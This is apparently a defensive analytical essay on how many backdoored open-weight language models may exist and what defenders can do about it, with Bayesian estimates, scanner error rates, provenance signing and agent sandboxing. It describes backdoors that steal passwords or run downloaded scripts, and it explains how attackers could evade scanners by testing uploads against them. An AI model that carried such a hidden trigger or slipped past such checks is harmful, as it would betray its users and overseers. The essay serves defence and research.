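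These figures cover only models that anyone can download. A state or an insider might instead alter a model inside one company, and scans of public hubs and studies of malicious packages give no basis for estimating how often that happens.

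## How much the silence tells us

The estimate of between one and a few dozen backdoored models on public hubs does not account for the fact that nobody has published a confirmed case. This silence should lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on the reporting probability *d*, which nobody has measured. A worried reader might prefer to ignore the silence, arguing that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

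### What the slogan means in medicine

In medicine, the slogan is a warning about small trials. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when it failed to find a statistically significant difference between two treatments. They describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by an amount that mattered to doctors, the trial would have had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were consistent with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

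Mistakes of this kind can delay a useful drug. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect. An analysis that combined the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 per cent.

A failure to find something can still be evidence. The trial of 100 patients was weak evidence because it would probably have found nothing whether or not there was a difference. If a trial with a 95 per cent chance of finding the difference had found nothing, that would have been stronger evidence. When someone reports that there is "no evidence" of a risk, Altman and Bland advise asking first whether there is any information at all. The same question applies to Microsoft's statement that it had not seen Lazarus used in the wild, which ITPro reports without saying how many models the company had checked.

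The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan cannot be literally true. He read it charitably as saying that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. A rival reading is that it is usually not *objective* evidence, because its weight depends on probabilities that are only somebody's opinion. Both readings fit backdoors, because the silence has some weight, but any figure for that weight depends on a guess at *d*.

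### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Start with the simplest case, in which there is either one backdoored model in use or none. Let *π* be the probability that somebody gives to its existence before considering the silence. If there is no backdoor, silence is certain, ignoring false reports. If there is one, silence has probability 1 − *d*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

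$$P(\text{backdoor exists} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + 1 - \pi}$$

Depending on *d*, the silence can be almost worthless as evidence or close to decisive. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should end at 49 per cent if *d* is 0.05, 33 per cent if it is 0.5, and 5 per cent if it is 0.95.

It always pushes in the same direction, though. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the reason, which is that the starting probability is a weighted average of the two probabilities that somebody could end up with:

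$$P(H) = P(\text{report})\,P(H \mid \text{report}) + P(\text{silence})\,P(H \mid \text{silence})$$

*H* is the claim that a backdoor exists. If a report would raise the probability of *H*, silence must lower it, because the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the starting probability. The slogan is strictly true only when *d* is zero.

### A guess at the reporting probability

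To become a confirmed case, a backdoor has to get through four steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody notices the odd behaviour in one case in five, that an investigator traces it to the weights in 30 per cent of those, that someone then shows it was deliberate in 30 per cent of what is left, and that half of the proven cases are published. Then

$$d = 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.009$$

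or fewer than one backdoor in 100. If investigators can name a culprit in 30 per cent of confirmed cases, the chance of a public attribution is 0.0027. With *d* at 0.009, someone who started at 50 per cent would end at 49.8.

All five inputs are invented, and small changes to them compound. Making each of the first four 50% smaller gives a *d* of about 0.0006, while making each 50% larger gives about 0.046, some 80 times higher. Even if the four inputs are each plausible, their product is much less certain.

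Vets have estimated chains like this for real diseases. Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, asked how likely Switzerland was to notice the return of *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that makes sheep and goats miscarry. Swiss law requires farmers to report every miscarriage, but the researchers put the chance that a farmer would call a vet at only 0.2. They put the chance that the vet would then take a sample at 0.5, and the chance that the test would detect the infection at 0.95. The product is 0.095, so about one infected flock in ten would be detected.

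That figure applies only to large flocks. The researchers assumed that a farmer would not report a single miscarriage, and an infected flock of fewer than 20 animals was expected to have at most one. The chance of detection was therefore zero for those flocks, which make up 81 per cent of the Swiss total. If 0.2 per cent of Switzerland's 23,236 flocks were infected, that would be about 46 flocks, of which only about three would have more than 40 animals. The chance that this kind of reporting would detect even one infected flock in a year was 29 per cent, so a country with trained vets, a legal duty to report and an accurate test would probably miss the disease that year.

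The same calculation for Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common and farmers knew the signs, gave a chance of 76 per cent, even though only about nine flocks would have been infected at the same prevalence. Flocks there were larger, and both farmers and vets were more alert.

Backdoored models probably vary at least as much as flocks do. A fine-tune with thousands of users who compare notes might have a *d* well above 0.009. One that a single company runs for a single purpose is more like the flock of a dozen sheep, and no amount of silence would be evidence against a backdoor in it. The Swiss figures for farmers and vets came from Hadorn's personal experience, and a guess at *d* for language models is bound to be rougher.

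### More than one backdoor

If there are *N* backdoored models and each has the same independent chance *d* of becoming a confirmed case, the chance that none has done so is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid N) = (1-d)^N$$

By the usual 95 per cent standard, the silence rules out any *N* for which the chance of seeing no cases is below 5 per cent. With *d* at 0.009, the upper limit is about 330 backdoored models. Someone who counts only public attributions has to use 0.0027 instead, which raises the limit to about 1,100. On these invented figures, the lack of confirmed cases is more than three times as informative as the lack of named attackers.

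| Real backdoors | Silence if *d* = 0.0027 | Silence if *d* = 0.009 | Silence if *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 95% |
| 13 | 97% | 89% | 51% |
| 100 | 76% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1,300 | 3% | Under 0.001% | Practically zero |

When *d* is small, (1 − *d*)<sup>N</sup> is almost the same as *e*<sup>−Nd</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent when *N* × *d* passes 3. The silence therefore puts an upper limit only on *N* × *d*. Thirty backdoors, each with a one-in-ten chance of exposure, would be about as likely to go unexposed as 3,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. Limiting the estimate of *N* itself requires a separate estimate of *d*.

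Two of the earlier estimates for public hubs were 13 and 1,300. If *d* is 0.009, someone who gave equal weight to 0, 13 and 1,300 before considering the silence should now give 53 per cent to 0, 47 per cent to 13 and practically nothing to 1,300. The silence is strong evidence against the high estimate but barely helps to distinguish between the other two.

Even the first of those results depends on the guessed probabilities of the four steps. If each step were half as likely, there would be a 48 per cent chance that 1,300 backdoors led to no publicly attributed case, and the same person should still put the probability of that many backdoors at about 19 per cent.

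### Shared authors and sudden discoveries

Real cases would not be independent. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in May 2026, investigators who had exposed one malicious repository then found six more with a similar loading script, all under one other account. The malicious part was ordinary code, but an attacker who backdoors weights could also reuse a method many times.

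This calculation still holds if one find leads to others, because silence means that nobody has made the first find. But silence is weaker evidence if related backdoors are all missed for the same reason. If one person plants the same topic trigger in seven models, a scanner that looks for fixed strings will probably miss all seven. Suppose that backdoors come in groups of seven which are either all exposed or all missed. Then 330 backdoored models give only about 47 independent chances of exposure, and the probability of silence rises from 5 per cent to 65 per cent. It would take about 2,300 backdoored models to bring that probability back down to 5 per cent.

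A breakthrough in detection would link the cases even more closely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has already built a scanner that exposes 90 per cent of backdoors and used it on every public model, and that otherwise no backdoor ever comes to light. The average chance of exposure is still 0.009, but silence from 330 backdoors would now have a probability of 99 per cent, because that is the chance that nobody has used such a scanner. Uncertainty about *d* generally makes silence more likely than the average chance of exposure would suggest. If nobody knows whether the available methods work, a long silence may mean only that they don't.

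Attention can also change how likely all cases are to be reported. Hadorn and colleagues give the example of bluetongue, a disease of cattle and sheep. Swiss farmers and vets reported three suspected cases in the first five months of 2007. The government began an information campaign in June, and 24 reports followed in the next four months. After the first confirmed case, in October, there were 61 reports in November. A first confirmed backdoor could similarly prompt more reports, so several more confirmed soon afterwards would not show that attackers had only just started.

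Hadorn and colleagues expect farmers to grow less alert as a disease disappears. If companies similarly stop looking for backdoors because nobody has found one, *d* falls, and each further year of silence is weaker evidence than the one before.

### Backdoors too young to have been found

A backdoor that somebody uploaded last week has had little time to become a case. If exposure is equally likely at any moment and takes *m* years on average, the chance that it has happened by age *t* is

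$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

If backdoors take an average of three years to be found, again an invented figure, the probability that a one-year-old backdoor has been found is 0.28. It would be 0.83 with the 209-day average for reported malicious packages, and 0.13 with the 6.9-year average for secretly held software flaws. With the three-year average, the formula gives the 0.2 chance of detection assumed earlier when a backdoor is about eight months old.

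If the attack is becoming more popular, most backdoors would be recent, and fewer would have been found. If backdoors take an average of three years to find, and attackers have uploaded models at a steady rate for the past three years, 37 per cent of those models would have been found by now. If uploads had doubled every year instead, the share would be 26 per cent.

If the trigger is a date, the chance of exposure changes over time. A model whose backdoor activates in 2027 may give its users nothing to notice in 2026, however many of them there are. Silence in December 2026 is therefore hardly any evidence about such a model, except to the extent that somebody has inspected its weights. Silence in December 2027, after the trigger date, would be stronger evidence.

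### How vets show that a disease is absent

Countries that export livestock have to show that their animals are free of certain diseases, using tests that sometimes miss an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets settle for less. They choose a low share of infected animals, the design prevalence, and ask how likely their testing would have been to find at least one case if the disease were that common. With design prevalence *p*, detection rate *s* and *n* animals tested, the answer is

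$$1 - (1 - ps)^n$$

If this comes to 95 per cent and every test is negative, they conclude that the disease is probably rarer than *p*, if it is present at all.

The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* uses "confidence" to mean the chance that surveillance would detect an infection if one were present. Readers can easily mistake this for the chance that the country is free of infection. If the chance of infection was 90 per cent before surveillance, a clean result at 95 per cent confidence still leaves a 31 per cent chance by Bayes' rule.

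A country can also count as "free" of a disease while a few of its herds are infected. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* gives the European standard for cattle, under which a country keeps its status if at least 99.8 per cent of herds are shown to be free. A model hub the size of Hugging Face could meet that standard while hosting 6,500 backdoored models.

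Scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, may be the closest match to a sleeper agent, because it has a long incubation period and no test can detect it in a live animal. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, the European Union no longer describes countries as free of classical scrapie and uses the term "negligible risk" instead. That term would also be more accurate than "free of backdoors" for a model that has passed a scan.

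### What a clean scan would rule out

For a medical trial that finds nothing, Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, recommend looking at the range of effects that the result still allows. The veterinary formula does this for a scan. Setting it to 95 per cent and solving for *p* gives, to a close approximation,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}$$

Suppose somebody scanned 1,000 randomly chosen public models and found no backdoors. If the scanner detected 88 per cent of backdoors, the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for fixed outputs, up to 0.34 per cent of public models could still be backdoored, or about 11,000 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face. If it detected 10 per cent of a realistic mixture of backdoors, not all with fixed triggers, the limit would be 3 per cent, or about 98,000 repositories.

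A much larger scan could do better, but only with a good scanner. If 13 models on the hub were backdoored, scanning a random quarter of the hub at a detection rate of 0.88 would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. At a detection rate of 0.1, even scanning every model would have only a 75 per cent chance.

Three differences between cattle and models make the bound less reliable than it looks. First, vets usually assume no false positives, because they investigate each positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. Meletis and colleagues caution that this assumption may fail where no confirmatory test exists. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models would flag about ten in a clean sample of 1,000, and somebody would have to clear all ten before the formula applied.

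Unlike a bacterium, an attacker can try the test beforehand. An attacker who runs a public scanner and uploads only models that pass has reduced *s* to nearly zero for those models, and dividing 3 by a number near zero gives no useful limit. A scan that never examines the weights has the same problem. Hodgkinson's null result from about 157,000 template-bearing models has an *s* of zero for backdoored weights, so even that many models can't give a useful limit on them.

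The choice of which models to test also matters. Vets often test the animals most likely to be infected, which finds more cases for the same effort. To estimate the risk to users, someone could instead sample models in proportion to their downloads. The bound would then apply to the share of downloads that are backdoored, though attackers can inflate download counts. The Hacker News reports suspicions that the fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads in 18 hours were partly artificial.

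Any such bound goes out of date. Vets revise their probability after each period of testing and allow for the chance that the disease has since been brought in. Let *q* be the probability that a backdoor exists after a silent year, and *i* the chance that an attacker introduces one during the next. The probability before the next round of evidence is

$$1 - (1-q)(1-i)$$

With *q* at 49.8 per cent and *i* at 10 per cent, the probability rises to about 55 per cent. A defender can therefore reasonably be more worried after a year in which nobody found anything, because the silence lowered the probability slightly and the new opportunities for attack raised it by more.

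### What each side gets right

Sceptics are right that the silence counts against some kinds of attack. A crude backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger, or sends passwords to a fixed address, leaves evidence that users can notice and investigators can use to prove an attack. If each such model had a 30 per cent chance of becoming a confirmed case, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases among ten would be less than 3 per cent. People exposed the malicious files and templates of 2026 quickly, so a fairly high figure is believable for attacks that leave readable evidence, though weights are harder to read. Hundreds of moderately well-hidden backdoors on public hubs also look unlikely, provided that *d* is not far below 0.009 and most of the backdoors are independent of each other.

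The worried side is right that the silence is very weak evidence against a few careful attacks. Suppose a state has backdoored three models, each used by one organisation, and each backdoor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is then 99.7 per cent. The silence therefore gives people almost no reason to change their minds, whether they previously thought such attacks probable or improbable. Their disagreement is about motives and opportunities.

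The silence barely changes the estimate of one to a few dozen backdoors on public hubs. With *d* at 0.009, there would be a 72 per cent chance of no publicly attributed case even if there were 36 backdoors. The silence does make zero and the lower end of the range somewhat more likely.

Altman and Bland caution that where public health is at stake, we must question whether absence of evidence is a good enough reason for inaction. They also want researchers to look for evidence against the suspected link, with an effort that reflects how serious the harm would be and how many people are exposed. For backdoors, that would mean scanning the weights of randomly chosen models with a method whose detection rate is known.

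### Treating silence as a sign of skill

The opposite mistake is to argue that the attackers must be very good because nobody has found a backdoor. Suppose somebody starts with a 50 per cent chance of no backdoors, a 25 per cent chance of one crude backdoor with a *d* of 0.5, and a 25 per cent chance of one skilful backdoor with a *d* of 0.01. Bayes' rule changes these probabilities as follows.

| Possibility | Before considering the silence | After |
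|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 50% | 57.3% |
| Crude backdoor | 25% | 14.3% |
| Skilful backdoor | 25% | 28.4% |

The argument from skill is partly right. The silence is a reason to think that any attacker is skilful, but not that an attacker exists. A skilful backdoor has become slightly more likely, but only because a crude one has become less likely. The probability of no backdoor has risen by more, so the total chance of a backdoor has fallen from 50 to about 43 per cent.

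If someone would take a confirmed case as proof of widespread attacks, and also takes the lack of one as proof of concealment, neither outcome can count against their belief. Under the averaging rule, the two outcomes cannot both raise the same probability. Evidence for hidden, expert attackers has to come from something else, such as a leaked document of the kind that exposed Dual_EC_DRBG, or a working trigger recovered from a model in use.

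## What defenders can do without knowing the rate

With the detectors that researchers published in 2026, a hub could in principle scan the weights of every model it hosts to try to measure how common backdoors are. If they are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and somebody will have to investigate each one. A company that wants to use a downloaded model still has to decide which precautions are worth taking without knowing the base rate.

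### Scanning everything

Hubs already scan uploads, but for malicious code rather than backdoored weights. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through a malware scanner whenever a repository changes, but Cornelißen found that the scanner skips files over 2 gigabytes. Hugging Face also uses other companies' scanners, which its *Third-party scanner* describes as protection against files that run code when a user loads them. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that one of these scanners has scanned 4 million models. That total is no evidence about backdoored weights, because the scanner was looking for exploits in the files.

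Suppose that a hub with 100,000 checkpoints scanned the weights too, and that ten of the checkpoints were backdoored. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

If all ten backdoors were Lazarus edits, the error rates in *Lazare, veni foras* would give these results:

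| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detector (91.4% and 9.7%) | About 9 | About 9,700 | 1 in 1,060 |
| GPT-6 Astra (72.8% and 1.0%) | About 7 | About 970 | 1 in 134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (56.1% and 1.9%) | About 6 | About 1,940 | 1 in 350 |

Astra would also leave about 99,000 clean models and three backdoored ones without a verdict. Each audit could take up to two hours, so auditing the whole hub might take 200,000 hours.

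The hub could save time by running the conventional detector first and giving Astra only the models it flagged. If their mistakes were unrelated, about seven backdoored models and 94 clean ones would still be flagged after both checks, so one alarm in 15 would be real. But their mistakes are probably related, because the researchers based part of the detector on what AI auditors had looked for. A clean model with a few odd neurons could be flagged by both.

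For half the alarms to be real, the conventional detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it was that low would take about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's earlier scanner raised no false alarms on 13. The highest false-positive rate consistent with that result, by the same standard, solves

$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

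so the scanner might wrongly flag as many as 21,000 of the hub's clean models, or none. Microsoft called the rate "low" when it announced the scanner. It also recommended using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

The calculation overstates how well the detectors would perform, because it assumes that every backdoor is a Lazarus edit, and real ones would not all be. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes BadEngram, an attack by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu. It hides a backdoor in a memory component that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one model, the attack changed about 0.02 per cent of the parameters. The conventional Lazarus detector checks a different part of the model.

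The same detectors are much more useful when a model is already under suspicion. If other evidence puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, an alarm from the conventional detector would raise it to 51 per cent. ITPro reports that Microsoft nevertheless wants hubs to scan every upload and tell users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

### When a precaution is worth its price

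A company does not need to know the base rate to decide whether to check a model. It can work out how high the rate would have to be for the check to pay for itself. If the check costs *c*, a backdoored model would cause a loss *L*, and the check prevents a share *r* of such losses, the break-even rate is

$$b^{*} = \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose the loss would be $5 million, and a $200 check would prevent it in 70 per cent of cases. These values are invented, but with them

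$$b^{*} = \frac{200}{0.7 \times 5{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{17{,}500}$$

The company now has to judge only whether the share of backdoored models among those it might choose is above or below the break-even rate of one in 17,500. If one employee guesses one in 1,000 and another guesses one in 10,000, both should want the check because both guesses are above that rate. Someone who guesses one in 20,000 would skip the check and someone who guesses one in 15,000 would run it, although no evidence available today could distinguish between those two rates.

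For a model picked at random from Hugging Face, the check would probably cost more than it saves. Even 36 backdoored models among 3.27 million repositories would be only one in 91,000. But companies don't pick at random, and an attacker who wants passwords would have more use for a coding model than for one that writes poetry. If ten of the 36 were among 20,000 coding fine-tunes that the company might consider, the rate would be one in 2,000, and the check would be worth almost nine times its price.

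The loss estimate also has to account for backdoors that never do any damage. If only one backdoor in ten was ever triggered on the company's machines, the break-even rate would rise to one in 1,750. False alarms also raise the break-even rate. If the check wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean models and each alarm cost $2,000 to investigate, the check would effectively cost about $394 and the break-even rate would be about one in 8,900. But a company that could not survive a $5 million loss might reasonably pay for the check even if the rate were below break-even.

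A $200 check makes little sense for the shop with the kettle model. If unfair summaries would cost the shop $2,000 in returned kettles, the check would pay for itself only if more than one model in seven were backdoored.

Some precautions are worth taking even if there are no backdoors, because they also prevent more ordinary trouble. This is the best argument for limiting an agent's permissions. Suppose that restricting what an agent can reach costs $200 per deployment and prevents 70 per cent of accidents, including mistakes by a model with no backdoor. If one deployment in 10,000 would otherwise have a $5 million accident, the restriction prevents an average of $350 in losses per deployment, which is more than it costs even without counting backdoors.

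### Comparing a model with its base

Microsoft's threat-intelligence team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. The comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. In one of the Lazarus experiments, the edit changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone with the original weights could find those seven neurons without knowing the trigger.

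Adapters make this easier, because a user can see how large the change is before applying it, though not what it does.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's helps much less with backdoors learned from poisoned examples. It misses any backdoor that was already in the base model, because the same weights appear in both models and cancel out. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors in pretrained weights survived fine-tuning by someone else.

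Subtracting the base model's weights also works only if the uploader named the right one. If the named model is unrelated, the differences will be large everywhere, so a user can tell that the claim is false but may not know which model to try instead.

Chang and colleagues tested two tools that might help, one from Cisco and one from VAIL. Both companies had staff on the research team. Cisco's tool compares models' weights, and VAIL's compares their responses to fixed inputs. The researchers used NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA had built from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models. For each Nemotron model, they listed the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184.

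| Base of the Nemotron model | Share of Qwen among similar models (Cisco) | Share of Qwen among similar models (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The order matches the documented ancestry in both columns, but these averages are far from enough to identify one model's parent. VAIL's tool also rated models built on NVIDIA's own base as more similar to Qwen than expected from the catalogue average. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which may explain the resemblance. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of ancestry, not proof. They grouped the models using NVIDIA's public documentation, so the results don't show how well the tools would work if an uploader tried to disguise a model's ancestry.

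### Signatures and records of origin

A signature shows only that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the method. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, and compares them with the list. If an intruder at a hub had altered even one weight or one line of the chat template, one of the hashes would no longer match.

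A publisher's signature improves on the hashes that Cornelißen advises teams to record for themselves, because it also covers the time between publication and download. A team records its own hashes when it approves a model, so they would miss anything an intruder had changed earlier.

CoSAI also wants publishers to sign claims about how they made a model and how it scored on tests. A signature shows who made the claims, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe them. An attacker with a throwaway account can sign a backdoored model, and every hash will match. Malicious files can also carry a real company's signature, as the SolarWinds updates did.

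Insiders are harder to defend against because somebody with access could alter a model after training but before the company signs it. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again on publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, and a public log of every signing. An insider who tried to publish a model in the company's name would then leave a log entry that the company could spot. Neither measure helps if the insider poisons the training data, because the company would then unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

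Signing is available now, but users have to know where to look for it. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the commands for checking a Granite model. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models automatically during upload. Publishers on Hugging Face can sign each change to a repository, as its *Signing commits with GPG* explains. Since June, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), they can also publish from an automated build system without storing an access token that could be stolen.

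Microsoft is adding similar protections to Foundry, its platform for AI models. The Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) lists checks on where a model came from and a rule that admits only trusted publishers. It says Microsoft is still working on signatures and automatic analysis of weights.

Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Help Net Security reported in October 2026, advises companies to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A company that uses an unsigned model should record the model's integrity as an open risk. That would probably apply to many of the fine-tunes that hobbyists upload.

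Users can avoid some of the uncertainty by choosing a different model. *Lazare, veni foras* advises them to prefer official releases with a traceable history, to ask vendors what they changed and how they audited the result, and not to treat popularity as evidence of safety. In May 2026 Hugging Face added a filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. Uploaders state their own models' ancestry, so a dishonest uploader could perhaps get past the filter by omitting it.

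A defender who chooses an official model gives up whatever made the fine-tune attractive, such as better Japanese or a smaller file. This hardly matters for the shop, since many official models can summarise reviews. The shop would still have to trust the developer's staff and everyone whose text went into the training data.

### Limiting what a backdoor can do

A backdoor in an agent can use only the access the agent has. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. These measures don't require access to the model's weights, so they also work for a model that a company rents through an online service.

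These limits would have stopped several attacks that researchers have demonstrated. The *Sleeper Cell* agent had to send stolen passwords to an outside server, and the Lazarus command had to download a script. A firewall that allows connections only to a short list of addresses would block both. It would not stop an agent that hid the passwords in a file and uploaded it to a site on the list, or one that wrote insecure code for the company to publish later. It also would not help the shop, because its model does harm through the text it writes.

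Human approval works best when people don't have to give it often. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, checking them takes nearly three hours. Most people would soon approve them without reading them. Microsoft suggests requiring approval only for high-impact actions, but its examples include running commands, which is most of what a coding agent does. A malicious command can also look normal, because people install many legitimate programs by downloading and running a script. An automatic monitor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues tested could leave far fewer commands for a person to check.

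Logs help after a backdoor has done damage. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends recording an agent's commands, file changes and network connections. If a company also keeps the prompts and the exact model file, it can search old activity when somebody discovers a trigger. For example, if a researcher reported in 2028 that a popular fine-tune steals passwords whenever it reads a file with a certain name, a company with logs could find every time its agent read such a file, see what the agent did next, and change the passwords the agent had sent out. The same records would provide the first evidence an investigator needs.

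How long to keep logs depends on how long backdoors stay hidden. If the time from a theft to the discovery of its trigger averaged three years and followed the same pattern as the earlier estimates of exposure, logs kept for one year would be deleted too soon in 72 per cent of cases. Keeping them for three years would reduce that to 37 per cent. Keeping logs longer also creates a risk, because they may contain customers' data and passwords that a thief would want. The company also has to store them where the agent cannot edit them.

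Some protection depends on watching for changes after deployment. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance recommends monitoring the repositories that distribute a model, along with new variants and newly reported flaws. Someone doing this in November 2026 could have noticed Mir2k rewriting its templates. The guidance also favours controls that a company can update quickly, such as input and output filters, because a retrained model may take much longer to arrive.

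### Making future silence informative

Precautions like these protect a company but don't reveal how common backdoors are. Learning that requires a search reliable enough that finding no backdoors would be evidence that they are rare.

Defenders can scan a random sample of popular fine-tunes, investigate every alarm, and publish the result even if they find no backdoors. Splunk and Düzgün have published broad surveys of this kind for chat templates, but not for weights. *Lazare, veni foras* reports audits of 103 public checkpoints, but the researchers used those models as clean examples and counted every alarm as a false positive. A survey would have to check whether any of the alarms were real.

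Astra would be better suited to such a survey than to checking a whole hub. For the survey, researchers need to know only what share of backdoors an auditor flags, so it does not matter that Astra almost never classifies a model as clean. A sample of 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms, which a small team could investigate by comparing each flagged model with its base. The researchers might want to keep their detector private so that attackers could not test uploads against it, but then outsiders would need another way to judge how well it worked.

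Planting harmless backdoors would let researchers estimate how often backdoors are discovered. With a hub's consent, they could upload fine-tunes that print a fixed phrase in response to a trigger, as the models in the main Lazarus experiments did, and count how many were discovered. PoisonGPT and BadSeek didn't measure how long discovery would have taken, because their makers announced them. The hub would have to agree not to alert its own scanning team. If it didn't tell users either, they would be running a tampered model without having consented, so the hub might prefer to test only its scanners. That would be safer, but it would not measure how often users notice odd behaviour.

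Suppose people found six of 20 test backdoors within a year. The estimated chance of noticing one would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 54. Raising the earlier assumption of 0.2 to 0.3 would increase *d* from 0.009 to 0.0135 and reduce the upper limit on the number of real backdoors that could all have gone unconfirmed from about 330 to 220. If nobody found any of the 20, the chance of noticing one would probably be below 14 per cent. Bringing that limit down to 1 per cent would take about 300 test backdoors, all of them undiscovered.

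The test would provide little evidence about the later steps, because a company that had been attacked might be less willing to report it than someone who found a test backdoor. Test backdoors could also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

If two teams search the same models independently, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. If one team finds *n*<sub>1</sub> backdoors, the other finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

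$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 backdoors and the other finds 10, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 18, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither found.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases. For example, Microsoft's auditors examined a set with 114 edited checkpoints, of which Astra flagged 83 and Opus flagged 64. If their successes were independent, about 47 checkpoints would appear on both lists and the formula would give the right answer. If Opus had found nothing that Astra missed, the overlap would be 64 and the estimate only 83. Similarly, two teams that both searched for fixed strings would miss backdoors triggered by a topic.

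The method also needs some discoveries, because the formula divides zero by zero while both lists are empty. For now, researchers could try it on malicious templates, which people do find, or on a set of test backdoors.

Shared incident reports would help with cases that companies discover but never publish. Neither the OECD's monitor nor existing reporting laws would reveal most of these. Microsoft's researchers told security teams at outside organisations about the Lazarus technique months before publication. They recommend following the example of computer emergency response teams, which already coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. A similar body could accept reports in confidence and publish only the totals.

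Those totals should include how many models companies checked as well as how many backdoors they found. If ten companies reported that they had compared 4,000 fine-tunes with their base models and confirmed no backdoors, we would learn far more than if they had said nothing. When somebody confirms a backdoor, their report should give the file's hash and the trigger, so that anyone who has run the file can search their logs.
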